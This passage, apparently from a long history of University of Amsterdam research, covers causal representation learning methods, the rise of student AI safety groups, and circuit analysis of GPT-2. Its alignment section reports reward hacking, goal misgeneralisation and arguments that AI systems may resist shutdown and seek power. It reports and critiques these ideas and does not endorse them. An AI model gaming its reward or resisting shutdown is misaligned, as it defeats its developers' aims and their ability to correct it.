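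Allowing effects within a frame lets in many false accounts of the same data. Suppose *C*₁ and *C*₂ have nothing to do with each other. A program could still represent them as

*Ĉ*₁ = *C*₁ and *Ĉ*₂ = *C*₁ + *C*₂

and add an arrow from *Ĉ*₁ to *Ĉ*₂. This fits equally well, because anyone who knows *C*₁ can predict the sum exactly as well as *C*₂ itself. An ordinary intervention on *C*₂ doesn't rule it out, since the false arrow can stay in place throughout.

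The researchers therefore required interventions that cut a variable off from its causes within the same frame, though earlier frames may still affect it. If *Ĉ*₂ were a real variable, such an intervention would make it independent of *Ĉ*₁. But *Ĉ*₂ is a sum that still contains *C*₁, so it remains dependent on *Ĉ*₁, which rules out the false account. Lippe and colleagues proved that variables with causes in the same frame are not identifiable without such interventions. If these interventions are available for every variable, both the variables and the graph are identifiable under the theorem's other assumptions.

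In practice, finding the variables and finding the graph depend on each other. iCITRIS keeps the graph fixed early in training, while the groups roughly form, and then adjusts it slowly. The better of its two versions learns the graph with ENCO, an earlier method by Lippe, Cohen and Gavves.

On rendered scenes with eight effects inside a frame, this version scored 0.96 with a leakage of 0.07, compared with 0.90 and 0.23 for CITRIS. It averaged 1.67 errors in the graph of those effects, compared with 5.67 for CITRIS. On a simplified pinball game, it scored 0.99 and CITRIS scored 0.90. Pinball violates several of the theorem's assumptions because the ball's movement is largely deterministic. The method can therefore work somewhat outside the conditions of its proof.

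### When nobody knows what an action affected

A robot knows how it moved its arm, but it may not know which variables the movement changed. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, dropped the requirement of known targets. The program sees only the images and the action *R*(*t*), for example the position of the arm. Each variable has two ways of behaving, such as when the arm touches it and when it doesn't, and a hidden switch selects between them:

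*I_i*(*t*) = *f_i*(*R*(*t*), *C*(*t* − 1)), which is 0 or 1

BISCUIT has to learn the switches as well as the variables. The tilted axes show why it helps that each switch is two-way. Suppose touching the ball in one way raises the average of *x* from 0 to 1, and touching it in another way does the same for *y*. Across the four combinations of these touches, *x* and *y* each have only two possible averages, but *u* can average 0, 0.71 or 1.41, and *v* can average −0.71, 0 or 0.71. A two-way switch cannot produce three averages, so the tilted axes cannot be the true ones.

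The proof also requires that no two variables always switch together, and that the effect of an interaction varies enough, for instance with an object's previous position. If the switches don't depend on the previous state, as few as ⌊log₂ *K*⌋ + 2 actions can give each of *K* variables a distinct switching pattern. For 18 variables, that is 6 actions, while an earlier method for a similar setting needed at least 2*K* + 1, or 37.

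BISCUIT did not keep what iCITRIS had gained, since it again rules out effects within a frame. The three methods make different demands:

| Method | What the program is told | Effects within a frame | Main demand on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITRIS | which variables each intervention targeted | no | no label determines another |
| iCITRIS | which variables each intervention targeted | yes, without loops | they cut off causes in the same frame |
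| BISCUIT | only the action taken | no | two modes per variable, with distinct patterns |

The most realistic test was a simulated kitchen with 18 variables, including the states of a stove and a microwave and the positions of an egg and a plate. The action was the location of a click on an object in the image. BISCUIT scored 0.96 with a leakage of 0.15, while the best of three other methods scored 0.63 with a leakage of 0.45. BISCUIT partly confused the egg with the plate, probably because the agent could hold only one at a time and the two could not occupy the same place.

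The researchers also edited the learned variables directly, replacing the stove and microwave parts of one image's encoding with those from another image. The decoder then produced an image of a lit stove with a raw egg in the pan. This combination never occurs in the simulator, where the egg cooks as soon as the stove comes on.

On a simulated robot hand that touches a cube, BISCUIT scored 0.97 and no other method exceeded 0.32. The gap is limited evidence that BISCUIT is better at causal learning, because the other methods failed to reconstruct the robot and the cube at all. BISCUIT avoided this problem by training its autoencoder separately. Lippe and colleagues acknowledge that extensive tuning might have helped the other methods.

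### A causal model for a language model to consult

A language model planning a task in a particular kitchen may rely on general knowledge about kitchens that is wrong for that one. In *Language Agents Meet Causality* (2024), John Gkountouras, Titov and colleagues, including Lippe and Gavves, gave a language model a learned causal model to consult. The system extracts the causal model's variables from images and links them to descriptions in ordinary language. The language model can then propose an action in words, receive a description of the expected result, and use it to choose the next step. The combination outperformed planners that relied on a language model alone, especially on longer plans.

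With this arrangement, an overseer could read the predicted states before the agent acts, but would not learn why the language model chose one plan over another. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of systems that use language models for causal questions, suggests extending the approach to teams of agents that build a shared causal model. Researchers are still studying when such models are useful to an agent, for example in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026).

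### A test on a real optical device

The results for CITRIS, iCITRIS and BISCUIT come from synthetic images. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), Gamella, Bing and Runge tested CITRIS and two other methods on a physical device whose true variables they controlled.

The device is a tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters in front of the camera. The experimenters set five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue light, and the angles *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ of the filters. The light that reaches the camera is proportional to

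cos²(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) + *β*

where *β* is a small constant, because the filters never block all the light. This formula involves only the difference between the angles, but reflections from the filter frames leave a halo at the edge of the image that gives away each angle separately. A network trained with the correct answers could read all five inputs from the images, so the images do contain the information.

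For CITRIS, the researchers made the inputs change over time. Red varied at random, green followed red, and blue followed green. One filter turned at random, and the other moved towards it or away from it depending on whether blue was brighter than red. On 70% of the steps, the researchers intervened on one randomly chosen input and recorded which one. They collected 100,000 images and used 80,000 for training.

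Over five runs, the average R² between each group and its own variable was 0.092, and the leakage was 0.620. The vector therefore contained some information about the inputs, but in the wrong groups. When the researchers repeated the test with noise-free images from a simulator of the device, the R² was still only 0.120.

That second result makes camera noise an unlikely main cause. Noise did seem to be the problem for another method, by Simon Buchholz and colleagues. The method's average correlation with the true variables was 0.891 on simulated images and 0.285 on real ones.

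The third method, multi-view causal representation learning, is also connected to Amsterdam through Magliacane, one of its authors. It needs no interventions and instead uses two or more sets of measurements, called views, that depend on some of the same variables. It is meant to recover these shared variables as a block. For example, a camera image and a light-meter reading both depend on the lamp's colour, but only the image depends on the filters.

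The multi-view method recovered the three colours from the camera and the light sensors. It failed on the filter angles, even though the second view in that case was a sensor that measures the angle almost directly. The part of the model that read the sensor had learned the angle, but the part that read the images had not.

### How much the failure counts against CITRIS

Gamella and colleagues ran only CITRIS-VAE, which the original paper warns can struggle when small details matter. CITRIS-NF might have done better on the filter angles, which affect the small halo around the edge of the image. This reasoning doesn't apply to the colours, which affect much of the image. If both angles scored zero, an average of 0.092 over five variables would mean the colours averaged only about 0.15. In the original tests, CITRIS-VAE never scored more than 0.09 below CITRIS-NF.

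They also did not use the Amsterdam researchers' measure for choosing the best model during training, because it requires the true values of the variables, which a real user would not have. Checks during training gave no sign that this omission made the result worse. They tried a different form of prior, a vector with as many entries as there were variables, a fixed assignment of entries to groups, and twice as much training. None of these helped, but they could not rule out that another architecture or more data would have worked. The inputs also changed over time in an artificial way, so the experiment tests only the step from variables to images.

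The theorem concerns the best possible model given unlimited data, a model that ordinary training may never find, so the failure doesn't contradict it. But the failure counts against using CITRIS as it stands, since an outside group ran the public code on images much simpler than the rendered scenes and did not get usable variables. The researchers could tell that the method had failed only because they had set the inputs themselves, a check that an overseer inspecting an unfamiliar system would not have.

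Gamella and colleagues revised their paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello, another author of the multi-view method, and his colleagues. They clarified that different inputs to the device do produce different images, as the theory requires, and corrected a statement about how they had scored the multi-view method. They argue that the field's theory is already quite advanced, and that turning it into reliable software deserves as much effort as further relaxing its assumptions.

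### Newer approaches

One possible reason for such failures is that the theory covers only part of what training does. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, write the objective of nearly all such methods as

task loss + *λ* · constraint

A network must keep the information its task requires and organise it to satisfy a constraint. In CITRIS, the task is to reconstruct the image, and the constraint is the prior that ties each group to one label. Research on causal methods has concentrated on the constraint. Li and colleagues paired several constraints with different tasks, such as reconstructing an image, filling in hidden parts of it, or matching two views of it. On the CausalVerse benchmark, how much a causal constraint helped depended strongly on the task. CITRIS might therefore do better with a different task, though nobody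 has shown this for the optical device.

Other researchers have tried to recover causal variables without interventions. Li et al. (2025), in *On the Identification of Temporal Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, allow effects within a frame, as iCITRIS does, but assume that each variable affects only a few others. They tested the method on simulations and on forecasting human movement from real data, but a good forecast doesn't establish that the method has found the true variables.

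Recovering the causal variables may be unnecessary if the only goal is robustness. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) look for features *φ*(*X*) of an input that predict a label *Y* equally well in different environments *E*, such as different hospitals. The right condition to impose on the features depends on how the data arise, and imposing the wrong one discards useful information. If a disease causes the symptoms in *X*, the features should be independent of the hospital among patients with the same diagnosis. If *X* causes *Y* instead, the diagnosis should be independent of the hospital among patients with the same features.

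Their method measures how badly each of three such conditions fails and gives most weight to the one it can satisfy while still predicting well. It achieved the best accuracy on three standard benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar kinds of images. This is more direct evidence of robustness than a high R² on rendered images of teapots, but the resulting features may not correspond to anything a person inspecting the model would recognise.

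*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover*, an October 2026 paper on learning causal structure from images, cites all three Amsterdam methods. In the summer of 2026, Magliacane taught the subject at Saarland University, and her lecture *Causal Representation Learning* reused slides from Amsterdam's deep learning course.

### Giving the variables names

Even a successful method leaves the variables it recovers unnamed. BISCUIT might store the microwave's state in the eleventh entry of its vector, on an arbitrary scale, and a person would still have to work out which entry that is. Lippe and colleagues suggested doing this with a few labelled examples.

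In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025), Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane proposed a framework that first applies a causal method to unlabelled data, then uses a small number of labelled examples to match the learned variables to concepts that people understand. For a linear version of the matching step, they proved a bound on how many labels are enough to get the right match with high probability. Their experiments included variables that CITRIS-VAE had learned from the rendered scenes.

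This part of Amsterdam's causal work comes closest to making a network inspectable. An overseer checking what a system had registered about a door would need a variable with the right name and the right content, and would rarely have thousands of labelled examples. However, the new guarantee assumes that the causal method has already separated the variables correctly, and CITRIS-VAE did not do so on the optical device.

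## Alignment arrives through doctoral students, 2022–2026

Alignment came to the University of Amsterdam mainly through doctoral students working on other topics. Tim Bakker, supervised by Max Welling, studied how to choose which measurements an MRI scanner takes. Leonard Bereska, a student of Efstratios Gavves, had published on predicting systems that change over time. Both had a background in physics. Bakker had read about the alignment problem in 2014 and expected to finish a master's degree and a doctorate before working on it, but deep learning advanced faster than that plan allowed.

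A small national community already existed. It had held a retreat in 2022 and set up a WhatsApp group, which had 115 members by the following November, according to HenningB and Herbert (2023) in *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum*.

### A talk to the computer vision group

On 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Bereska gave the VIS Lab a talk titled *AI Alignment* (Bereska, 2023). Bereska offered colleagues both selfish and moral reasons to care about alignment. A public scare about AI might threaten their jobs, and alignment research could offer them an alternative. Misaligned systems might also endanger humanity, or at least delay the use of AI.

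Bereska also showed that in three years, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had moved from 2064 to 2032 for AI that can do any task a human can. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave 2059. He concluded that such AI would probably arrive within his colleagues' lifetimes, but that the date was very uncertain.

Most of the talk was about how training goes wrong. In one example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack one LEGO block on another and rewarded it for raising the red block. The robot flipped the block over, which raised its underside without stacking anything. In another, the reward was correct but the agent still learned the wrong goal. It had to visit spheres in a particular order, and because another player always visited them in that order during training, the agent learned to follow that player. When the player took a wrong route in the test, the agent followed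 it just as skilfully and lost points at every step.

Bereska suggested two kinds of remedy. One was interpretability, including methods for detecting whether a model internally treats a statement as true. The other was to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves, for instance by splitting a task into parts small enough to check, or by having two AI systems criticise each other's answers in a debate. Debate relies on the assumption that finding a flaw is easier than producing a good answer. He ended by asking his colleagues to apply their expertise to alignment and inviting them to join a reading group.

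### Bakker's argument from optimisation

Bakker's *AI alignment blog* (2023), posted on AMLab's website that October, links to a primer on alignment for lay readers and machine learning researchers, and to an essay on "viewing AI risk through the lens of optimisation". The primer also relies heavily on that idea. To optimise is to push the world into states that would otherwise be very unlikely, such as having a quintillion dollars in the bank, an example from *Optimization & AI Risk*, a short essay by another writer. Bakker similarly defines intelligence as the degree to which a system's actions can be expected to achieve its goals.

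Training is also a form of optimisation. Developers choose a measure of success, and training searches an enormous space of possible programs for one that scores well. Nobody writes the resulting program or knows in detail how it works, so the developers depend on the measure being right.

Bakker's main example of a bad measure is social media. Engineers who wanted people to be engaged trained their systems to maximise clicks, and the systems learned to promote clickbait. A made-up formula shows why a stronger optimiser makes this worse. Suppose that clicks rise steadily with how sensational a headline is, *s*, while the benefit to readers is

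*s*(4 − *s*)

The benefit is greatest at *s* = 2 and falls to zero at *s* = 4. A weak system that can only produce headlines up to *s* = 2 raises both clicks and benefit, so its developers will think they chose a good measure. A stronger system that can reach *s* = 6 gets three times as many clicks but leaves readers with a benefit of −12.

Even with a perfect measure, training may produce a system that pursues something else. Bakker compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but did not make that their goal. People instead evolved a taste for sugar and fat, which helped when food was scarce and now leads them to eat too many doughnuts. An AI system could likewise behave well in training but badly in situations its training did not cover.

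For a wrong goal to lead to catastrophe, the argument also requires that the system be more capable than people at the tasks that matter and that it have instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing because they help with almost any other goal. The usual examples are staying in operation, gathering resources and removing opponents. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different agents will share such goals. Bakker compares such a system to people who have nothing against ants but bulldoze an anthill because it is in the way of a road they are building.

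Bakker was less sure that AI systems would have goals. The language models of 2023 did not seem to pursue goals coherently, though users could give them goals and further training might create them. According to the primer, most researchers thought it unsafe to build very capable systems by training them as agents with reinforcement learning. Developers now routinely train models this way, so the argument that AI systems will have goals is stronger than when Bakker wrote.

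The primer also describes slower routes to disaster, in which people gradually hand over decisions to systems they don't understand, or a small group uses well-aligned AI to rule everyone else. No technical proposal had the whole field's confidence, so Bakker called policy "an absolutely crucial part of the solution" and wanted to slow the largest training runs. To show that experts were worried, Bakker cited a 2022 survey in which 48% of machine learning researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Only 162 of the survey's 738 respondents had answered that question, as acknowledged in a footnote, and 17% of the researchers contacted had responded to the survey.

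### Where the argument is weakest

Optimising an imperfect measure is not always harmful. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow the same bell curve. The best-scoring of 100 options will have a true value about 1.8 standard deviations above average, and the best-scoring of 10,000 about 2.7 above. As the search widens, the top score overstates the true value by more, but the chosen option still improves. Harm on the scale Bakker feared requires something closer to the clickbait case, where a powerful system can reach options for which a higher score means a lower true value.

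*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives a more formal version of the optimisation argument. Its title refers to Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Developers specify their aims imperfectly, and training on limited data adds further errors, so a model's learned objective will differ from what they intended. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how strongly it optimises, because without one, instrumental convergence would lead to a loss of human control.

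That last step is the most disputed. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Bakker and Bereska had both cited a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple illustration of the theorem, switching off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves ten others open, so an agent whose favourite outcome is picked at random will choose to stay on ten times out of eleven. But an agent that prefers to stay on may be content to keep working, which is far from disempowering humanity. Bakker had also noted that the theorem assumes perfect agents with random goals, and that real systems are neither perfect nor given goals at random.

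The argument also tends to treat a system as having a single, stable goal, but a language model can take on many characters, depending on the prompt. Bereska (2023) discussed this complication in a November keynote at an ELLIS meeting in Delft. He presented the view that a model trained to predict text can simulate agents with many different goals without having any of those goals itself. He asked whether a simulated agent could "break out", and whether RLHF might turn the model itself into an agent. These questions call for experiments on real models, and by then his own research was on mechanistic interpretability.

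The objections barely weaken the first half of Bakker's argument, since there are many examples of systems exploiting a faulty reward. They count more against the primer's repeated conclusion that a misaligned system would be "actively working against our goals". A system that maximises clicks aims neither to help nor to harm its readers, and whether it would resist correction is a separate question. But Bakker's final claim was only that there is some chance of a very bad outcome, and that chance is enough to justify research even if Thorstad is right.

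### A student group and a panel

In September 2023, Bereska and several other doctoral students founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam, now called AI Safety Amsterdam. ChatGPT and an open letter about the dangers of AI had been a "wake-up call" for them, according to *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary*, an article in the university's news outlet Folia (Stoop, 2024). Bereska said that competition between researchers at the science campus could hinder collaboration, and that the university focused mostly on making AI more capable.

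The group's first large event was an online talk by OpenAI researchers, which groups in Amsterdam, Delft, Eindhoven and Groningen jointly hosted for more than 1,500 people. A panel on AI risks, "From Today to Doomsday", which ELLIS sponsored, followed in October. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the keynote. She was also known for a long report forecasting when AI would transform the economy, and Bereska had used that report in his talk.

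Four researchers then took questions for an hour. Bakker was the only doctoral student among them. Eric Nalisnick worked on probabilistic models and on building human knowledge into AI, Iris Groen used brain recordings to study human vision, and Jakub Tomczak, of Eindhoven University of Technology, had written a textbook on generative models. The slides of the Amsterdam AI Safety Initiative list six questions for them, but no answers:

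- Which risks worried them most, from misuse and social bias to an AI takeover?
- What makes alignment difficult, and how bad could misalignment be?
- How did they deal with working in a field whose results can do both good and harm?
- Which technical solutions looked promising, and what could technology not solve?
- What would happen to humanity if machines surpassed people in general ability?
- What would count as transformative AI, when might it arrive, and were current methods leading there?

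The first question listed both bias and takeover, which gave people from the university's fairness programmes a way into the discussion. Two of the panellists were permanent university staff, which also helped because the Dutch safety groups had little support from established academics. Representatives of these groups met that autumn to compare notes, and HenningB and Herbert published the number of people each group had reached with its introductory courses and hackathons (short events where teams work on a research problem).

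| City | Completed a course | Attended a hackathon |
|---|---|---|
| Delft | 48 | 55 |
| Groningen | 40 | 7 |
| Utrecht | 35 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 20 | 6 |
| Tilburg | 19 | 6 |

Amsterdam had one of the smallest safety groups in the country, despite having one of the largest AI faculties. In all the cities, people who finished a course had few ways to continue, because there were hardly any jobs, practical projects or senior mentors. The representatives planned working groups to address this, but by their second meeting they had realised that nobody had the time.

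The Amsterdam group grew over the next year from a handful of researchers to 60 students and doctoral students. Bereska told Stoop that he had expected researchers to join and was surprised that so much of the concern came from students. Few of the university's researchers were formally working on the subject.

### Lectures and master's projects

Adding AI safety to the teaching was easier than finding senior researchers to work on it. Bereska approached lecturers in person and found them open to the idea. He taught part of a section on AI safety in the master's course on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. By Bereska's account, the section had three topics. Leon Lang, a fellow doctoral student, prepared RLHF, and Bakker prepared developmental interpretability, which studies how structures form inside a network during training. Bereska prepared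 mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the steps of a network's computation and tests the results by intervening on parts of the network.

His own supervision changed quickly, according to his list of student projects. Of the seven students who started with him before November 2023, most worked on medical scans and none on the inside of neural networks or the behaviour of language models. Nine of the 12 who started between then and July 2024 worked on one of those two subjects. Thijmen Nijdam, for example, used a sparse autoencoder to study a transformer trained on the board game Othello. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites hidden states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Amir Sahrani examined how a transformer sorts a list, and Kieron Kretschmar worked with the outside group Cadenza Labs on how language models represent truth.

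Two of the nine brought these methods closer to the university's work on fairness. Tarmo Pungas looked for the mechanisms behind bias in language models by trying to extract what the models internally represent as true, an idea from alignment research. Alexia Mureșan asked whether using language models in hiring reduces or worsens discrimination. Most of these master's projects lasted only a few months, so they are better evidence of what students wanted to learn than of new results.

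Alignment also reached the university through physicists. In May 2025, Jan Pieter van der Schaar and Karthik Viswanathan of the University of Amsterdam organised a two-day workshop with AREA Science Park, a research centre in Trieste, on geometric and statistical methods for interpreting language models. They expected about 40 people. The first day covered the shape of a model's hidden states and how it changes from layer to layer, and the second covered circuits and features. Bereska presented a way to measure superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Martha Lewis, also of the university, reported that GPT models did much worse on many altered versions of analogy problems they had seemed able to solve. The last session was meant to identify long-term problems, including some in AI safety, where physics might help.

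### Courses and a research hub in 2026

Students now run AI Safety Amsterdam. Its *About us* page lists Andreea Ioana Chivu as director and two co-directors, Ana Paula Castillo and Julia Belloni, a master's student in AI. The group is affiliated with the university, and its stated mission is to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by advanced artificial intelligence". In early 2026, the group invited applications for two courses, one on technical safety and one on governance. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, wrote the material, and local volunteers lead the discussions.

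ELLIS still provides a link to the faculty. The *Local AI Initiatives* page of the University of Amsterdam's ELLIS unit lists plans for an AI safety community alongside long-running seminars on deep learning and language. The community would run courses, hackathons, weekly discussions of new papers, and a research group that publishes its work.

Research has been the hardest part of AI Safety Amsterdam to build. Its *Research Hub* matches students with supervisors, but lists only one supervisor, Leon Eshuijs, who appears to have taken over the interpretability group from Bereska. It also lists only one project, still in progress, on how networks represent concepts and what that could mean for safety. Amsterdam therefore still has the shortage of mentors that the Dutch groups described in 2023, although AI Safety Amsterdam offers beginners more than it did then.

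### Safe AI Netherlands

Safe AI Netherlands (SAIN) now does some of the coordination that the groups had no time for in 2023. It grew out of the Groningen group and has chapters in Groningen, Utrecht and Amsterdam. Its director, Alexander Müller, a master's student at the University of Groningen, reports that more than 100 students have taken its course on AI safety, ethics and society, and that its research hub has four experienced supervisors, up to assistant professor level. SAIN has also worked with Westerkwartier, a municipality near Groningen, on rules for using AI.

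SAIN has a wider remit than the Amsterdam group. It wants AI's effects on society to be "just and positive", and the AI Safety Initiative Groningen likewise covers both existing and potential harms. A wider remit makes it easier to work with a town council, which has to make decisions about AI now, but it could leave less time for work on overseeing systems more capable than people. Müller's research combines the two concerns. One of his projects, EU-Agent-Bench, measures how often AI agents built on language models break European law. An agent that breaks the law while carrying out a harmless request is both a problem for regulators and a small, testable case of misalignment.

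A separate Dutch Network for AI Safety, which works with SAIN, launched at the *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, which it hosted with BlueDot Impact and EA Netherlands. EA Netherlands is part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to find the best ways of doing good. Bakker had founded the movement's Amsterdam group in 2016, seven years before the university had its own safety group.

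### Where the early members went

Bakker left the university in 2024 and joined QUVA's sponsor, Qualcomm, as a senior researcher. Bakker lists AI safety as one of three research topics there, alongside reinforcement learning and reasoning in language models. Bakker has stayed on AI Safety Amsterdam's advisory board, and has also spoken about the risks of AI at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and written about them in the newspaper NRC.

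Jesse Hoogland, who studied physics in Amsterdam, went into alignment full-time and co-founded Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how networks develop during training. Its work draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of a trained network's effective complexity. Bakker gave a talk on the theory at the 2025 workshop, where Stan van Wingerden of Timaeus showed how to use it to track attention heads as they take on different roles.

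## Finding circuits in language models, 2023–2026

Michael Hanna, the ILLC doctoral student whom Pezzelle and Belinkov supervise, came to interpretability from linguistics but learned to find circuits from people who work on AI safety. Hanna spent January 2023 in REMIX, a research programme at the American AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. In a project from that programme, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien tried to explain one narrow ability of GPT-2 small, choosing a number larger than one it has just read.

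### Completing a span of years

A typical prompt was *The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17*, which a model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. The researchers generated such prompts from 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as *war* and *pilgrimage*, with start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. They left out years such as 1700 because GPT-2 reads them as a single token, so the token *00* would never have followed *17* in its training data.

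If *s* is the last two digits of the start year and *p*(*y*) is the probability of the continuation *y*, their main measure was

Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* > *s*, minus Σ *p*(*y*) for *y* ≤ *s*

The score runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect score, so the researchers also measured how sharply the probabilities change at the start year, as *p*(*s* + 1) − *p*(*s* − 1). The average was 0.06, which is small but shows that the answers depend on the start year. The probabilities fell 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because few wars in the training data lasted longer.

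### Path patching

Pasting a hidden state from one run into another, as in the earlier example about the dogs, changes everything computed from that state afterwards. If the prediction changes, the researcher can't tell whether the component acted on it directly or through later components. Path patching changes only what one component passes along one route. To test the direct route from the feed-forward block in layer 10 to the output, the researchers did the following:

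1. They ran GPT-2 on a copy of the prompt in which the start year ended in 01, so 1732 became 1701, and saved the block's output.
2. They ran GPT-2 on the original prompt, but used the saved output wherever the block contributes directly to the prediction. Layer 11 still received the block's normal output.
3. They recorded how much the main measure fell.

After 1701, nearly any two digits are acceptable. A block that helps rule out early years therefore stops doing so when it gets the altered prompt, and the model puts more probability on wrong answers.

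The researchers tested the direct route of every attention head and feed-forward block in this way. The feed-forward blocks in the last four layers (8 to 11, counting from 0) mattered most, along with one head in layer 9. But a feed-forward block processes each position separately, so at the end of the sentence it cannot get information directly from the earlier position of the start year. The researchers therefore worked backwards, patching the routes that lead into each block, and found six more heads in layers 5 to 8. The finished circuit has seven heads and four feed-forward blocks.

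To check the circuit, the researchers gave the altered prompt to the whole model except along the circuit's paths. The main measure was 0.727, about 89% of the original 0.817 (the paper gives 89.5%). When they gave the altered prompt to the circuit and the normal one to everything else, the measure fell to −0.366. The circuit is therefore necessary for the task and almost sufficient. The test was somewhat lenient, though, because the earlier steps that feed the seven heads also ran on the normal prompt, and the main version of the circuit does not include those steps.

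### What the parts do

Identifying the heads and blocks involved does not explain how they produce the answer, so the researchers multiplied each component's output by the matrix that GPT-2 uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for tokens. This technique, known as the logit lens, roughly shows which tokens a component makes more likely.

When the start year is *1732*, the heads in the circuit raise the score of *32* more than that of any other token. They attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence, where the blocks use it to do the comparison in stages. The table shows how much performance drops after patching each block's direct route to the output, and after patching its routes through later blocks.

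| Block | Direct route | Through later blocks | Years it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% | no greater-than pattern |
| 9 | 28% | 32% | all later years |
| 10 | 56% | 16% | all later years |
| 11 | not given | none possible | roughly the next 50 years |

Block 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them one at a time made almost no difference. No single neuron computes "greater than", because each one always pushes the same set of years up or down, and only the strength varies. Together, the ten most important neurons roughly performed the comparison.

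GPT-2 depended much less on the ordering of its hidden states by year than a plot of them suggested, which matters to anyone who uses probes. When the researchers plotted the hidden states that enter the blocks, the states lay in order of start year, which looked like a basis for comparing numbers. But removing the plot's dimensions changed performance very little, and erasing everything a linear probe could read about the year from the heads' output lowered the main measure only from 0.817 to 0.647.

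The circuit also worked outside the original task. It accounted for 98.8% of performance on a prompt about when something started and ended, and 88.9% on one about a range of prices. It accounted for 67.8% on a rising sequence of years, which increased to 90.3% when the researchers added another block and two heads.

GPT-2 also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. Given *The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17*, it uses the same components and predicts years after 1732. But for *1732 is smaller than 17*, where the circuit would have given a correct answer, GPT-2 relies on other components and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues placed the mechanism between memorised answers and a general grasp of numbers. The blocks may work as a lookup table that the model uses whenever the sentence appears to fit.

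### Estimating the effect of every connection

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. Testing each with its own run is slow, and larger models have more edges and take longer to run. In 2023 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every edge from only two forward runs and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients in training. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

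(*z*′_*u* − *z_u*) · ∇_*v* *L*

Here *z_u* is the output of *u* on the normal prompt, *z*′_*u* is its output on the altered one, and ∇_*v* *L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of *v*. The loss *L* is the task measure with its sign reversed. The formula estimates the change in the loss by multiplying the change in *u*'s output by this gradient. The estimate would be exact if the loss were linear.

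EAP can miss an important edge when the loss is flat at the normal prompt. Suppose a component's output *z* lowers the loss until *z* reaches 1 and has no effect beyond that, so that *L* = −min(*z*, 1). If *z* is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one, patching would raise the loss from −1 to 0, a large effect. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of (0 − 3) × 0 = 0 and discards it.

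Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, noticed that EAP is nearly the same calculation as an older way of scoring input words, and that researchers had already found a remedy for that method's zero gradients. The remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. Their version, EAP-IG, scores an edge as

(*z*′_*u* − *z_u*) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇_*v* *L*(*z*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*z* − *z*′)), summed over *k* = 1 to *m*

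where *z* and *z*′ without subscripts are the vectors for the words of the two prompts. The model runs on a blend of the two, which starts close to the altered prompt and ends at the normal one. With *m* = 5, and if the component's output changes steadily with the blend, the made-up example has slopes measured at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. Only the first is −1 and the rest are 0, so the average is −0.2 and the score is 0.6. The true effect is 1, and more steps would get closer to it, but 0.6 is enough to keep the edge. The researchers used five steps, which in theory makes EAP-IG five times slower than EAP.

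Blending also lets researchers use a more general loss, the divergence between the patched model's predictions and the normal model's, which needs no task-specific measure. EAP cannot use this loss because it takes the slope at the point where the two sets of predictions are identical, and the slope there is always zero.

### Faithfulness and overlap

A circuit is worth studying in place of the whole model only if it behaves like the whole model. To test this, Hanna and colleagues kept the edges inside a circuit normal and corrupted all the others. The input to each component *v* became

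Σ [*i_e* *z_u* + (1 − *i_e*) *z*′_*u*]

where the sum runs over the edges into *v*, and *i_e* is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not. They then scaled the result so that they could compare tasks:

faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

In this formula, *m* is the circuit's performance, and *b* and *b*′ are the whole model's performance on normal and altered prompts. If the whole model scores 0.8 and −0.4, a circuit that scores 0.6 has a faithfulness of 1.0/1.2, or 0.83. The goal was a circuit with 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

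They tried six tasks on GPT-2 small, including the year spans, verb agreement, a gender-bias task and naming a country from its capital. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the input words to the first feed-forward block too low, though little else works without it, and many of the heads it chose received no input from the rest of the circuit. EAP-IG avoided this mistake. Its circuits scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP's on capitals, and its small circuits scored about 0.1 higher on the year spans.

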